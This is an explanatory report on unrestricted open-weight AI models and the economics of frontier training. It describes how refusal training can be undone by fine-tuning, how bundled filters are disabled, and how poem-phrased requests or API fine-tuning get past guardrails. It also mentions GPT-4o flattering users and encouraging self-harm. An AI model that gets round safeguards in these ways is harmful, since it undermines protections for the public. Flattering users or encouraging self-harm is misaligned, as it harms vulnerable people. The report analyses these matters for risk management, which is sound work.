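# Unrestricted open-weight AI models and the cost of training at the frontier

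## What an unrestricted open model is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. An unrestricted model is one that rarely or never refuses a request, either because its developer released it that way or because somebody changed it afterwards. Many open-weight models are restricted and decline to explain how to build a bomb, as commercial chatbots do. But anyone who has the weights can change them, so unrestricted models usually start as open-weight models.

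How much the lack of restrictions matters depends on how capable the model is. An unrestricted model that knows little carries little risk and little benefit. The harder case is an unrestricted model at the frontier, meaning the capability level of the best publicly available models at a given date. Whether anyone will be able to download one depends on who can train it and who would release its weights.

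### Models, weights and training compute

The models discussed here are foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, introduced the term for any model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion parameters. People use "parameters" and "weights" interchangeably, though their meanings differ slightly.

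A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next token. At the start of training, the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are useless. The training software compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts and considerable programming skill. Developers call this stage pre-training. In post-training, they then adjust the same weights using examples of good answers and rewards for completed tasks, until the model behaves like an assistant.

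Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts it at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which divides most of the weights into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, not the total. Open-weight models now range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

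Training produces a set of files full of numbers. The files cost almost nothing to copy, even though producing them can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access that developers can give to a model. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. The second is hosted access, such as a chatbot app. The third is access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. At the fourth, customers can also use the API to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Models at these four levels are closed because the developer keeps the weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 are examples. At the fifth level, users can download the weights and run them on any hardware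 that can hold them. The sixth adds the training code and data with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions.

People often loosely call everything from the fifth step up "open source". Someone who downloads only the weights can run and alter the model but could not recreate it from scratch. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Fully open models do exist, and Lambert (2026) lists several in *Open Language Models*, including the OLMo family, which he helped build.

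Licences vary as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Other developers ask large commercial users for a separate agreement, or forbid certain uses. Lambert notes that courts have tested little of this. A licence is a contract, so the files on a user's disk still work if the user breaks its terms.

For the matter of refusals, the missing data and code hardly count. The weights are enough.

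### Where the restrictions sit

A commercial chatbot can refuse a request in two places, one of which is the model itself. In refusal training, a part of post-training, the developer uses harmful requests to adjust the model's weights until it is likely to decline them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes legions of workers who instruct models when and how to refuse.

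A provider can also put safeguards in the system around the model. A filter, often a small model itself, checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. Software monitors accounts for patterns of abuse. The provider can ask customers who they are and ban those it objects to. These system-level safeguards run on the provider's machines.

Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too, but they don't get the monitoring or account checks. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can easily disable it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies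 after release, and that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes open-weight models itself, which gives this conclusion some credibility.

"Only" is a little too strong, according to the framework itself, because a developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. No later user can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But such a model tries and fails rather than refusing, and a user who has the missing information from elsewhere can still give it to the model.

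Publication is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download more than 3 million times a month, as Casper and colleagues observe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of downloadable models: no way to withdraw them, no way to monitor their use, broader access, easier customisation, and the ability to run and adapt them locally.

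Closed models' safeguards can still fail. Users get past refusals with clever phrasing (writing the request as a poem has worked), and Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's guardrails by fine-tuning it through the API. But the provider has a chance to notice, close the account and patch the model.

### Three routes to an unrestricted model

A developer can publish a model with weak refusals or none. A company that releases weights straight after pre-training does this by default, because the model has had no refusal training.

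A modified model is a released model whose refusals have been removed by someone other than its developer. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary users don't need to make difficult modifications themselves, because a skilled team can strip the safeguards and re-release the model for others to download. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The largest models are harder to modify because just running them takes substantial computing power, and Tse and colleagues expect the risk from these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

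A company can also run a modified model on its own servers and sell access to it. Such a product is technically closed, because the customer never receives the weights, but it belongs here because the seller can start from weights that another company published. Customers need only a web browser to use the unrestricted model. Unlike a model that users run themselves, however, it has a provider who can keep records, receive a court order or add a filter.

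### Capacity and willingness

Will there be an unrestricted model at the frontier? The answer turns on two conditions, and it is easy to run them together.

Capacity means money, chips and know-how. Bengio and colleagues put the development cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Chips are also a political matter. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that publishes the weights of its Kimi models, of using banned Nvidia chips. Few teams know how to keep a training run going for months across thousands of processors.

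A developer's willingness to release an unrestricted model depends on how the release could hurt it afterwards. A company with a famous brand does not want to be associated with bomb recipes. Business customers want products that will not embarrass them, and lawmakers can impose duties or penalties. Bengio and colleagues mention these reputational, legal and commercial pressures when discussing theft, and remark that someone who stole a closed model's weights would face none of them.

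| | Willing to let a model go unrestricted | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to train at or near the frontier** | No clear case in December 2026. Moonshot AI comes nearest: it publishes the weights of its best model, but first removed hacking-related material from the training data. | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed and train them to refuse. |
| **Unable** | People who strip refusals from released models; companies that sell access to the results; a thief with a stolen copy. | A business that runs a downloaded model as it came and adds filters of its own. |

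An unrestricted frontier model could appear even if the top left cell always stays empty, because no single actor has to meet both conditions. A developer can pay for the training and publish the weights with the refusals in place, and someone who could never have trained the model can then remove them. The developer only has to be willing to publish weights, which is a much weaker condition than being willing to publish a model that answers anything. Whether an unrestricted frontier model appears this way therefore depends largely on how close the best published weights are to the frontier and how well their refusals withstand attempts to remove them.

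### Early cases, 2022–2023

In August 2022 the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator small enough to run on a good gaming computer. The release included a filter that blanked out images it classed as sexual, but the filter was a separate piece of code, and users removed it by editing a few lines. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models of this type have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

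Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little lasting effect. These were raw pre-trained models, so there was hardly any refusal training to remove.

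Mistral AI, a Paris start-up only a few months old, released Mistral 7B in September 2023 by posting a download link. The model had about 7 billion parameters and a permissive licence. Mistral also published a version that followed instructions, and said that this version had no moderation mechanisms. In this case the developer itself was willing to release an unrestricted model, but the model was much less capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

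### The largest open-weight models in late 2026

The largest open-weight models now come from China. Until the summer of 2026, the biggest Chinese models were LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. On 27 July, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date and reported that Alibaba had promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

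Moonshot then trained K3 further and introduced the result, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, at first only through its own apps and API. It put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes it as the world's largest open model by parameter count. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists the same two figures for K3, so the two models share that place.

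So the improvement came from training, not size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits a much larger post-training effort. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, scored 66.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%.

Moonshot said it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version, K3.1 Pro, solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts lowered the score by about ten points, far less than the gain since July, so anyone who downloaded K3.1 Pro still got a much stronger hacking tool than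 K3.

K3.1 Pro is also the most capable open-weight model, about three months behind the best closed model, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The largest recent releases from elsewhere are less than half its size. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about 1 trillion parameters, in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon's Ergo, the most capable American open-weight model on Raschka's list, came out on 1 December and has 1.1 trillion parameters.

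## What it costs to train a frontier model

Published figures for the cost of training a model range from under $5 million to tens of billions of dollars. Many of them are correct but cover different expenses. The lowest include only the final training run, which produces the released model. The highest include everything a company spends on computing in a year, including the cost of answering customers' queries. A newcomer building a model near the frontier would pay something in between, and that cost limits how many developers can try.

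### The final training run

Estimating the cost of training a model starts with compute, which is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Moonshot AI has published both inputs for Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. The model uses about 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then continued training it on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion, or about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

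Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, turn FLOP into dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

GPUs are the chips that do most AI training. The peak is the number of operations a chip can do each second under ideal conditions, which for Nvidia's H800 is 9.89 × 10¹⁴, just under a quadrillion. Real training runs are much slower, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a run achieves, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 to rent one chip for an hour.

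At 25% utilisation, one H800 performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train K2.5 would take about 6.5 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $13 million. The estimate falls to $7 million under the most favourable assumptions (35% utilisation and $1.50 per GPU-hour) and rises to $33 million under the least favourable (15% and $3).

DeepSeek published the GPU-hours for its V3 model of December 2024, which allows a rough test of the formula. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 25% utilisation, the formula predicts 3.7 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million, all on H800s, which implies 33% utilisation. That is near the top of the assumed range, partly because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster.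 The formula is accurate enough to distinguish a $10 million training run from a $100 million one, but not from a $15 million one.

| Training run | FLOP | GPU-hours at 25% utilisation | Cost at $2 an hour | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 million | $7 million | $4–17 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 million | $13 million | $7–33 million |
| GPT-5 (speculative) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 74 million | $150 million | $80–370 million |
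| Any run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 112 million | $225 million | $120–560 million |

The GPT-5 row is less reliable than the Kimi rows because OpenAI has not published the model's size or its training tokens, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a speculative outside estimate. The range in the last column reflects only the uncertainty about utilisation and rent, so the true range is wider. The calculation also assumes the run used H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and OpenAI has no reason to use. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, GPT-5's final run cost about eleven times as much as K2.5's.

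Moonshot AI gave no token count when it introduced Kimi K3, so the formula can give only a cost per token. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 blocks of weights for each token, but including the parts that always run, it has about 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2.5. Every 10 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $14 million. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, as it did for K2.5, pre-training K3 cost roughly $42 million. Moonshot also says K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, meaning it gets more capability from the same compute.

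Post-training can cost more than a FLOP count suggests. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the attempts that succeed. The model must generate each attempt one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At 5%, each operation costs five times as much as at 25%. This matters for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose gains over K3 came from much more post-training.

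The formula also allows the work to be spread over any number of chips, but a developer cannot do that. To finish K2.5 in three months at the assumed speed, Moonshot would have needed about 3,000 H800s running together without a break. Training GPT-5 in the same time would have taken about 34,000. A developer has to find a data centre that can supply all those chips at once, connect the chips and keep the run going when some of them fail.

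### What the cheap headlines leave out

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value as investors reacted to how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to have trained its models. The figure in most of the headlines was $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated it in its technical report on V3 by multiplying 2.8 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek also said there that the figure covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Readers who compared it with an American laboratory's annual budget were therefore comparing the cost of one training run with a laboratory's total spending for a year.

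In November 2025, CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length before answering, for $4.6 million. Moonshot's founders later said on Reddit that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it. The formula gives $4 million to $17 million for K2's pre-training, so $4.6 million is believable as the price of a run on cheap chips used efficiently, but it is far too low as the price of developing the model.

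Rental prices don't show how much it costs to buy the chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, which OpenAI or its supplier needed before training could start. It estimated the cost of the final training run at only $40 million, because that figure covers just electricity and the value the chips lost during the run.

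Cottier and colleagues also priced the same kinds of runs at cloud rental rates. These estimates were about twice as high on average, since a cloud company's rent includes its profit. A start-up that rents pays the higher price but avoids the up-front cost of buying hardware. Denain and Wu found that the Chinese developer MiniMax rents all the computing for its research and that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, rents most of its own.

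### Research budgets

Companies rarely disclose how much experiments add to the cost of training, but MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used those accounts to find what each company spent on research compute, which covers experiments, synthetic data, models that were never released, and final training runs. They estimated the cost of the final runs separately by applying the formula above to the companies' published models. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024, when part of the company's spending went to GPT-4.5.

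| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs in dollars | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |

The three companies spent between about $3.40 and $9.40 on other research computing for each dollar they spent on final runs. They differ greatly in size, and OpenAI works under different laws and sells different products from the other two, so the pattern is probably not a result of one company's accounting.

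The exact percentages are much less certain. Companies pay for computing some months before they release the resulting model, so Denain and Wu compared each Chinese company's spending with the models it released in a window one quarter later. They drew random values for utilisation and rent from their ranges 50,000 times and looked at the spread of the results. They applied each draw to all the models at once, reasoning that if chip prices are low one year, they are low for every company. This keeps the errors from cancelling out, which makes the error bars wide.

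MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only narrow its training cost to between $5 million and $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This lower figure is an underestimate, because they removed Hailuo from the final runs but could not remove the research behind it from the total. Z.ai's 12.3% is probably too high. Its accounts show what it paid outside computing services for research but don't separately report research on its own hardware, so the true total is larger and the share smaller.

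These are also shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would differ. Engineers keep the chips busy during a final run, whereas experiments involve crashes, debugging and idle time, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues assumed a much smaller overhead. They estimated that the total compute behind a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, based on what was known about GPT-3, two openly documented models (OPT-175B and BLOOM) and Meta's computing infrastructure. The shares in the table imply 4 to 10 times. Part of the gap arises because Cottier and colleagues aimed to count only the experiments and failed attempts behind one particular model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers ran, including work that led nowhere or fed into later models. The wider count is more useful for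 judging who can stay near the frontier, because a company must also pay for the research that its next model will build on.

If Moonshot divides its spending as these three companies did, K2.5's $13 million run would be part of a research compute budget of roughly $60 million to $135 million. A developer that can copy what others have learned may need a smaller budget, and final runs would then take up a larger share of it. MiniMax's numbers fit that idea, but Z.ai's don't.

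### Staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They went through the lists of contributors, guessed how much of their time each person had given (5% to 80% for most of the models) and multiplied by typical pay, with a middle value of $330,000 a year. Without company shares, which make up much of the pay at these firms, staff accounted for 19% to 33%. Electricity accounted for only 2% to 6%.

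Staff make up a smaller share of expenses in company accounts, but those totals also include marketing and customer service. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, MiniMax spent 15% of its total on staff and 45% on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. For Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 59% in the first half of the year. For Anthropic, Epoch relied on press reports from December 2025, which put the year's expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models and about $2.7 billion for running them for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else, so the cost of Anthropic's researchers is not listed separately.

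Z.ai's staff cost $72 million in those six months. Someone who planned to train a model like K2.5 for $13 million, but had to hire a comparable team for half a year, would spend several times as much on staff as on the training run.

### How costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. The cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027, and concluded that only the best-funded organisations could keep up. They also quoted a steeper forecast from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the following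 two years.

Total spending has since grown faster than that trend. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing in November added the third quarter, when the company spent nearly another $10 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares this with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year.

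Some of Anthropic's increase reflects higher prices. The company swung to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation: Anthropic had used $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. About half of the quarter's computing bill therefore went to this more expensive capacity.

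These totals include the computing that serves Anthropic's customers, so they are higher than its training costs. In Epoch's figures for 2025, training took about 60% of the company's compute spending. If that share still held, research compute would have been around $6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The true figure is probably lower, because revenue in that quarter alone was nearly four times the total for 2025, and serving customers takes chips.

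Final training runs seem to have grown much less than the budgets. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. At the rates used above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million, or a little over 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter alone. (Some laws use the same number as a threshold for regulating a model.)

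Kaplan's statement is consistent with the $1 billion projection, because Cottier and colleagues were projecting the cost of the single most expensive model from any company, and Kaplan's word "most" allows for larger Claude models. But his statement suggests that a developer could reach the frontier in 2026 with a final run that cost a fraction of $1 billion. Amodei's forecast of $10 billion runs also looks far too high for the typical Claude model.

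The size of the companies' chip fleets supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company has computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H800. Working together on one job at 25% utilisation, that many chips would finish the speculative GPT-5 run in under two days. OpenAI could not do this in practice, since its chips are in different places and many are busy serving customers, but the final run of a model like GPT-5 clearly does not take up most of the company's capacity.

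### Access to chips

The chips a developer can buy depend on where it is based. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of the H100 for Chinese customers, but the department extended the restriction to the H800 a year later. Nvidia next designed the much weaker H20. The rules have changed repeatedly since, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

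The restrictions raise training costs, as the formula shows. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, but Denain and Wu note that its memory and its connections to other chips are slower. They therefore assumed lower utilisation than Epoch normally does, which makes every run more expensive. The H20's peak speed is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, less than a sixth of the H800's. At 25% utilisation, K2.5 would have needed about 43 million GPU-hours on H20s instead of 6.5 million. To finish in three months, Moonshot would have had to power and coordinate about 20,000 H20s.

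Moonshot has not said which chips it trained K3 on. According to the notes to its launch announcement, the company ran some coding benchmarks on H20s instead of the H100s that the official version specifies, and it recalibrated the speed targets in another benchmark. It also had K3 write software for chips from an unnamed "alternative vendor". None of this settles the White House's accusation that Moonshot used banned chips, because a company may well train and test a model on different hardware.

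Export controls have not kept Chinese developers from training very large models, since the biggest open-weight models in the world are Chinese. But the controls can make each experiment more expensive and limit how many a company can run at once. Most research compute goes to experiments, so this may be a heavier burden than the higher cost of the final run.

### Where the money comes from

Anthropic has far more money than it has so far needed for training. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including short-term investments and a credit line. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November,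 says the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over roughly two decades, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo puts the commitment to Google's cloud at $121.3 billion. Nolan reports that much of the total is for Anthropic's own dedicated infrastructure, which is meant to replace expensive short-term capacity. Such infrastructure costs far more than any training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

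Lenders have been willing to help finance AI companies' spending. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout. Investors have also tolerated large losses at OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on accounts published by the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times.

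Chinese developers have much less money to spend. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. MiniMax took in $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $314 million. Z.ai took in $27 million in six months and spent $312 million. Both depend on investors to cover the difference, and their stock market listings gave them a new way to raise money. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. It held a funding round in October 2026.

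Developers therefore fall into rough tiers. Only some of them publish accounts, so the lower half of this table rests partly on inference.

| Yearly spending on computing | Who | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of billions of dollars | OpenAI, Anthropic; probably Google DeepMind, with Meta and SpaceXAI at or somewhat below this level | OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion in 2026; Anthropic's third quarter, which comes to nearly $40 billion a year |
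| Not disclosed, but with a large business to draw on | Amazon, Alibaba, Meituan | Income from retail, cloud services and delivery |
| Hundreds of millions | Z.ai and MiniMax; probably Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral | The Hong Kong accounts; the size of the models that the others have released |
| Up to tens of millions | Small start-ups and research institutes | Enough for a final run like K2.5's, with little left for experiments |

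The order within the top row is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind, whose chips could have equalled between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s. Anthropic was then well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising, search and cloud customers, so outsiders cannot tell how many their AI laboratories get.

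Moonshot's research compute spending is a guess based on K3. If the final run cost $42 million and made up the share of research compute that Denain and Wu found, the total would be about $190 million to $440 million. K3.1 Pro's heavier post-training would raise that. The $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute in a year would pay for less than a day and a half of Anthropic's computing at its recent pace, and the top of Moonshot's range would pay for about four days.

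Most of the largest open-weight models come from the two middle rows. For Amazon, Alibaba and Meituan, the price of a training run is small compared with their other investments, and they decide what to release based on what suits the rest of their business. Moonshot and Z.ai, without a larger business to draw on, have to keep persuading investors to pay for research whose results they then give away, while competing with companies that can run many times more experiments.

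## How developers with less money catch up

Moonshot AI stays within a few months of the best closed models on a small fraction of Anthropic's computing budget, so it must be getting more out of each dollar. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, considers three ways to do that. A developer can find better methods before its richer rivals do, copy methods they have already found, or train on their models' outputs. Ho asks whether these could make up for a tenfold gap in compute, which is roughly what many open-weight developers face. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

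A reduction in training costs narrows the gap between richer and poorer developers only if it helps the poorer ones more. If costs halve for everyone, a developer with ten times the budget can still afford ten times as much training.

### The falling price of a given capability

Methods and data improve every year, so it takes less and less compute to train a model of a given ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, and then assumed that

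capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, and it averaged 0.168 across three generations of Llama models. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

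If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a developer that waits four months to match a closed model needs 1.8 times less compute than the original took (6^(4/12)). After seven months it needs 2.8 times less. A tenfold cut takes about 15 months (12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 6). Open-weight models have lately followed closed ones by roughly three to seven months, which is too short for waiting alone to close a tenfold gap. After seven months, a developer with a tenth of the original compute would still need 3.5 times as much as it has.

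The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, depending mostly on which Llama generation they used to find k. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an earlier study's range of two- to sixfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the figure | Saving after 4 months | Saving after 7 months | Time to a tenfold saving |
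|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Bottom of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 40 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 15 months |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 2.1-fold | 3.6-fold | 13 months |
| 20-fold | Ho and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 alone | 2.7-fold | 5.7-fold | 9 months |

Waiting would be enough for developers with less money to catch up only if the estimate at the very top of Ho and colleagues' range were right. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes seven months. The estimate comes from Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues say they are suspicious of it.

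The 15-month estimate also holds only if the follower's compute stays constant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A follower whose compute grows equally fast stays the same factor behind the leader's current compute. But relative to any one closed model, its effective compute grows 6 × 5 = 30-fold a year, which makes up a factor of ten in about eight months. A constant tenfold gap in compute therefore corresponds to a lag of about eight months, even without distillation. Actual lags are somewhat shorter, which leaves less to be explained by distillation than the size of the gap suggests. The calculation applies only to a follower that can pay for fivefold growth every year and has access to the latest methods.

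### Finding better methods first

A developer that invents a better method can train a stronger model on the chips it already has. Inventing the method takes researchers' time and computing for experiments.

DeepSeek has more than once found ways to reduce the computing resources its models need. Its multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing what a model stores about earlier tokens. GRPO, its reinforcement learning technique, compares several of a model's attempts at the same problem, so DeepSeek does not have to train a second model to estimate how good each attempt is. Ho suggests that a shortage of chips might encourage such work because savings matter more and a risky idea that fails wastes a smaller training run.

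A more recent case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI claims has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. In its technical report, the company derives this figure from scaling curves, which show how a model improves as its pre-training compute grows. It credits the gain to sparser use of the model's weights, better training and data recipes, and two architectural changes. Kimi Delta Attention lets most of the layers that process context keep a running summary of fixed size, so long documents need much less computing. Attention Residuals lets each layer draw selectively on the results of earlier ones.

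K2 came out in July 2025, a year before K3, so Moonshot's gain is smaller than the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the field. The comparison is loose because their figure includes better post-training and Moonshot's does not. Still, Moonshot seems to have gained more from spending than from efficiency. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, and if it trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training compute was about six times K2's.

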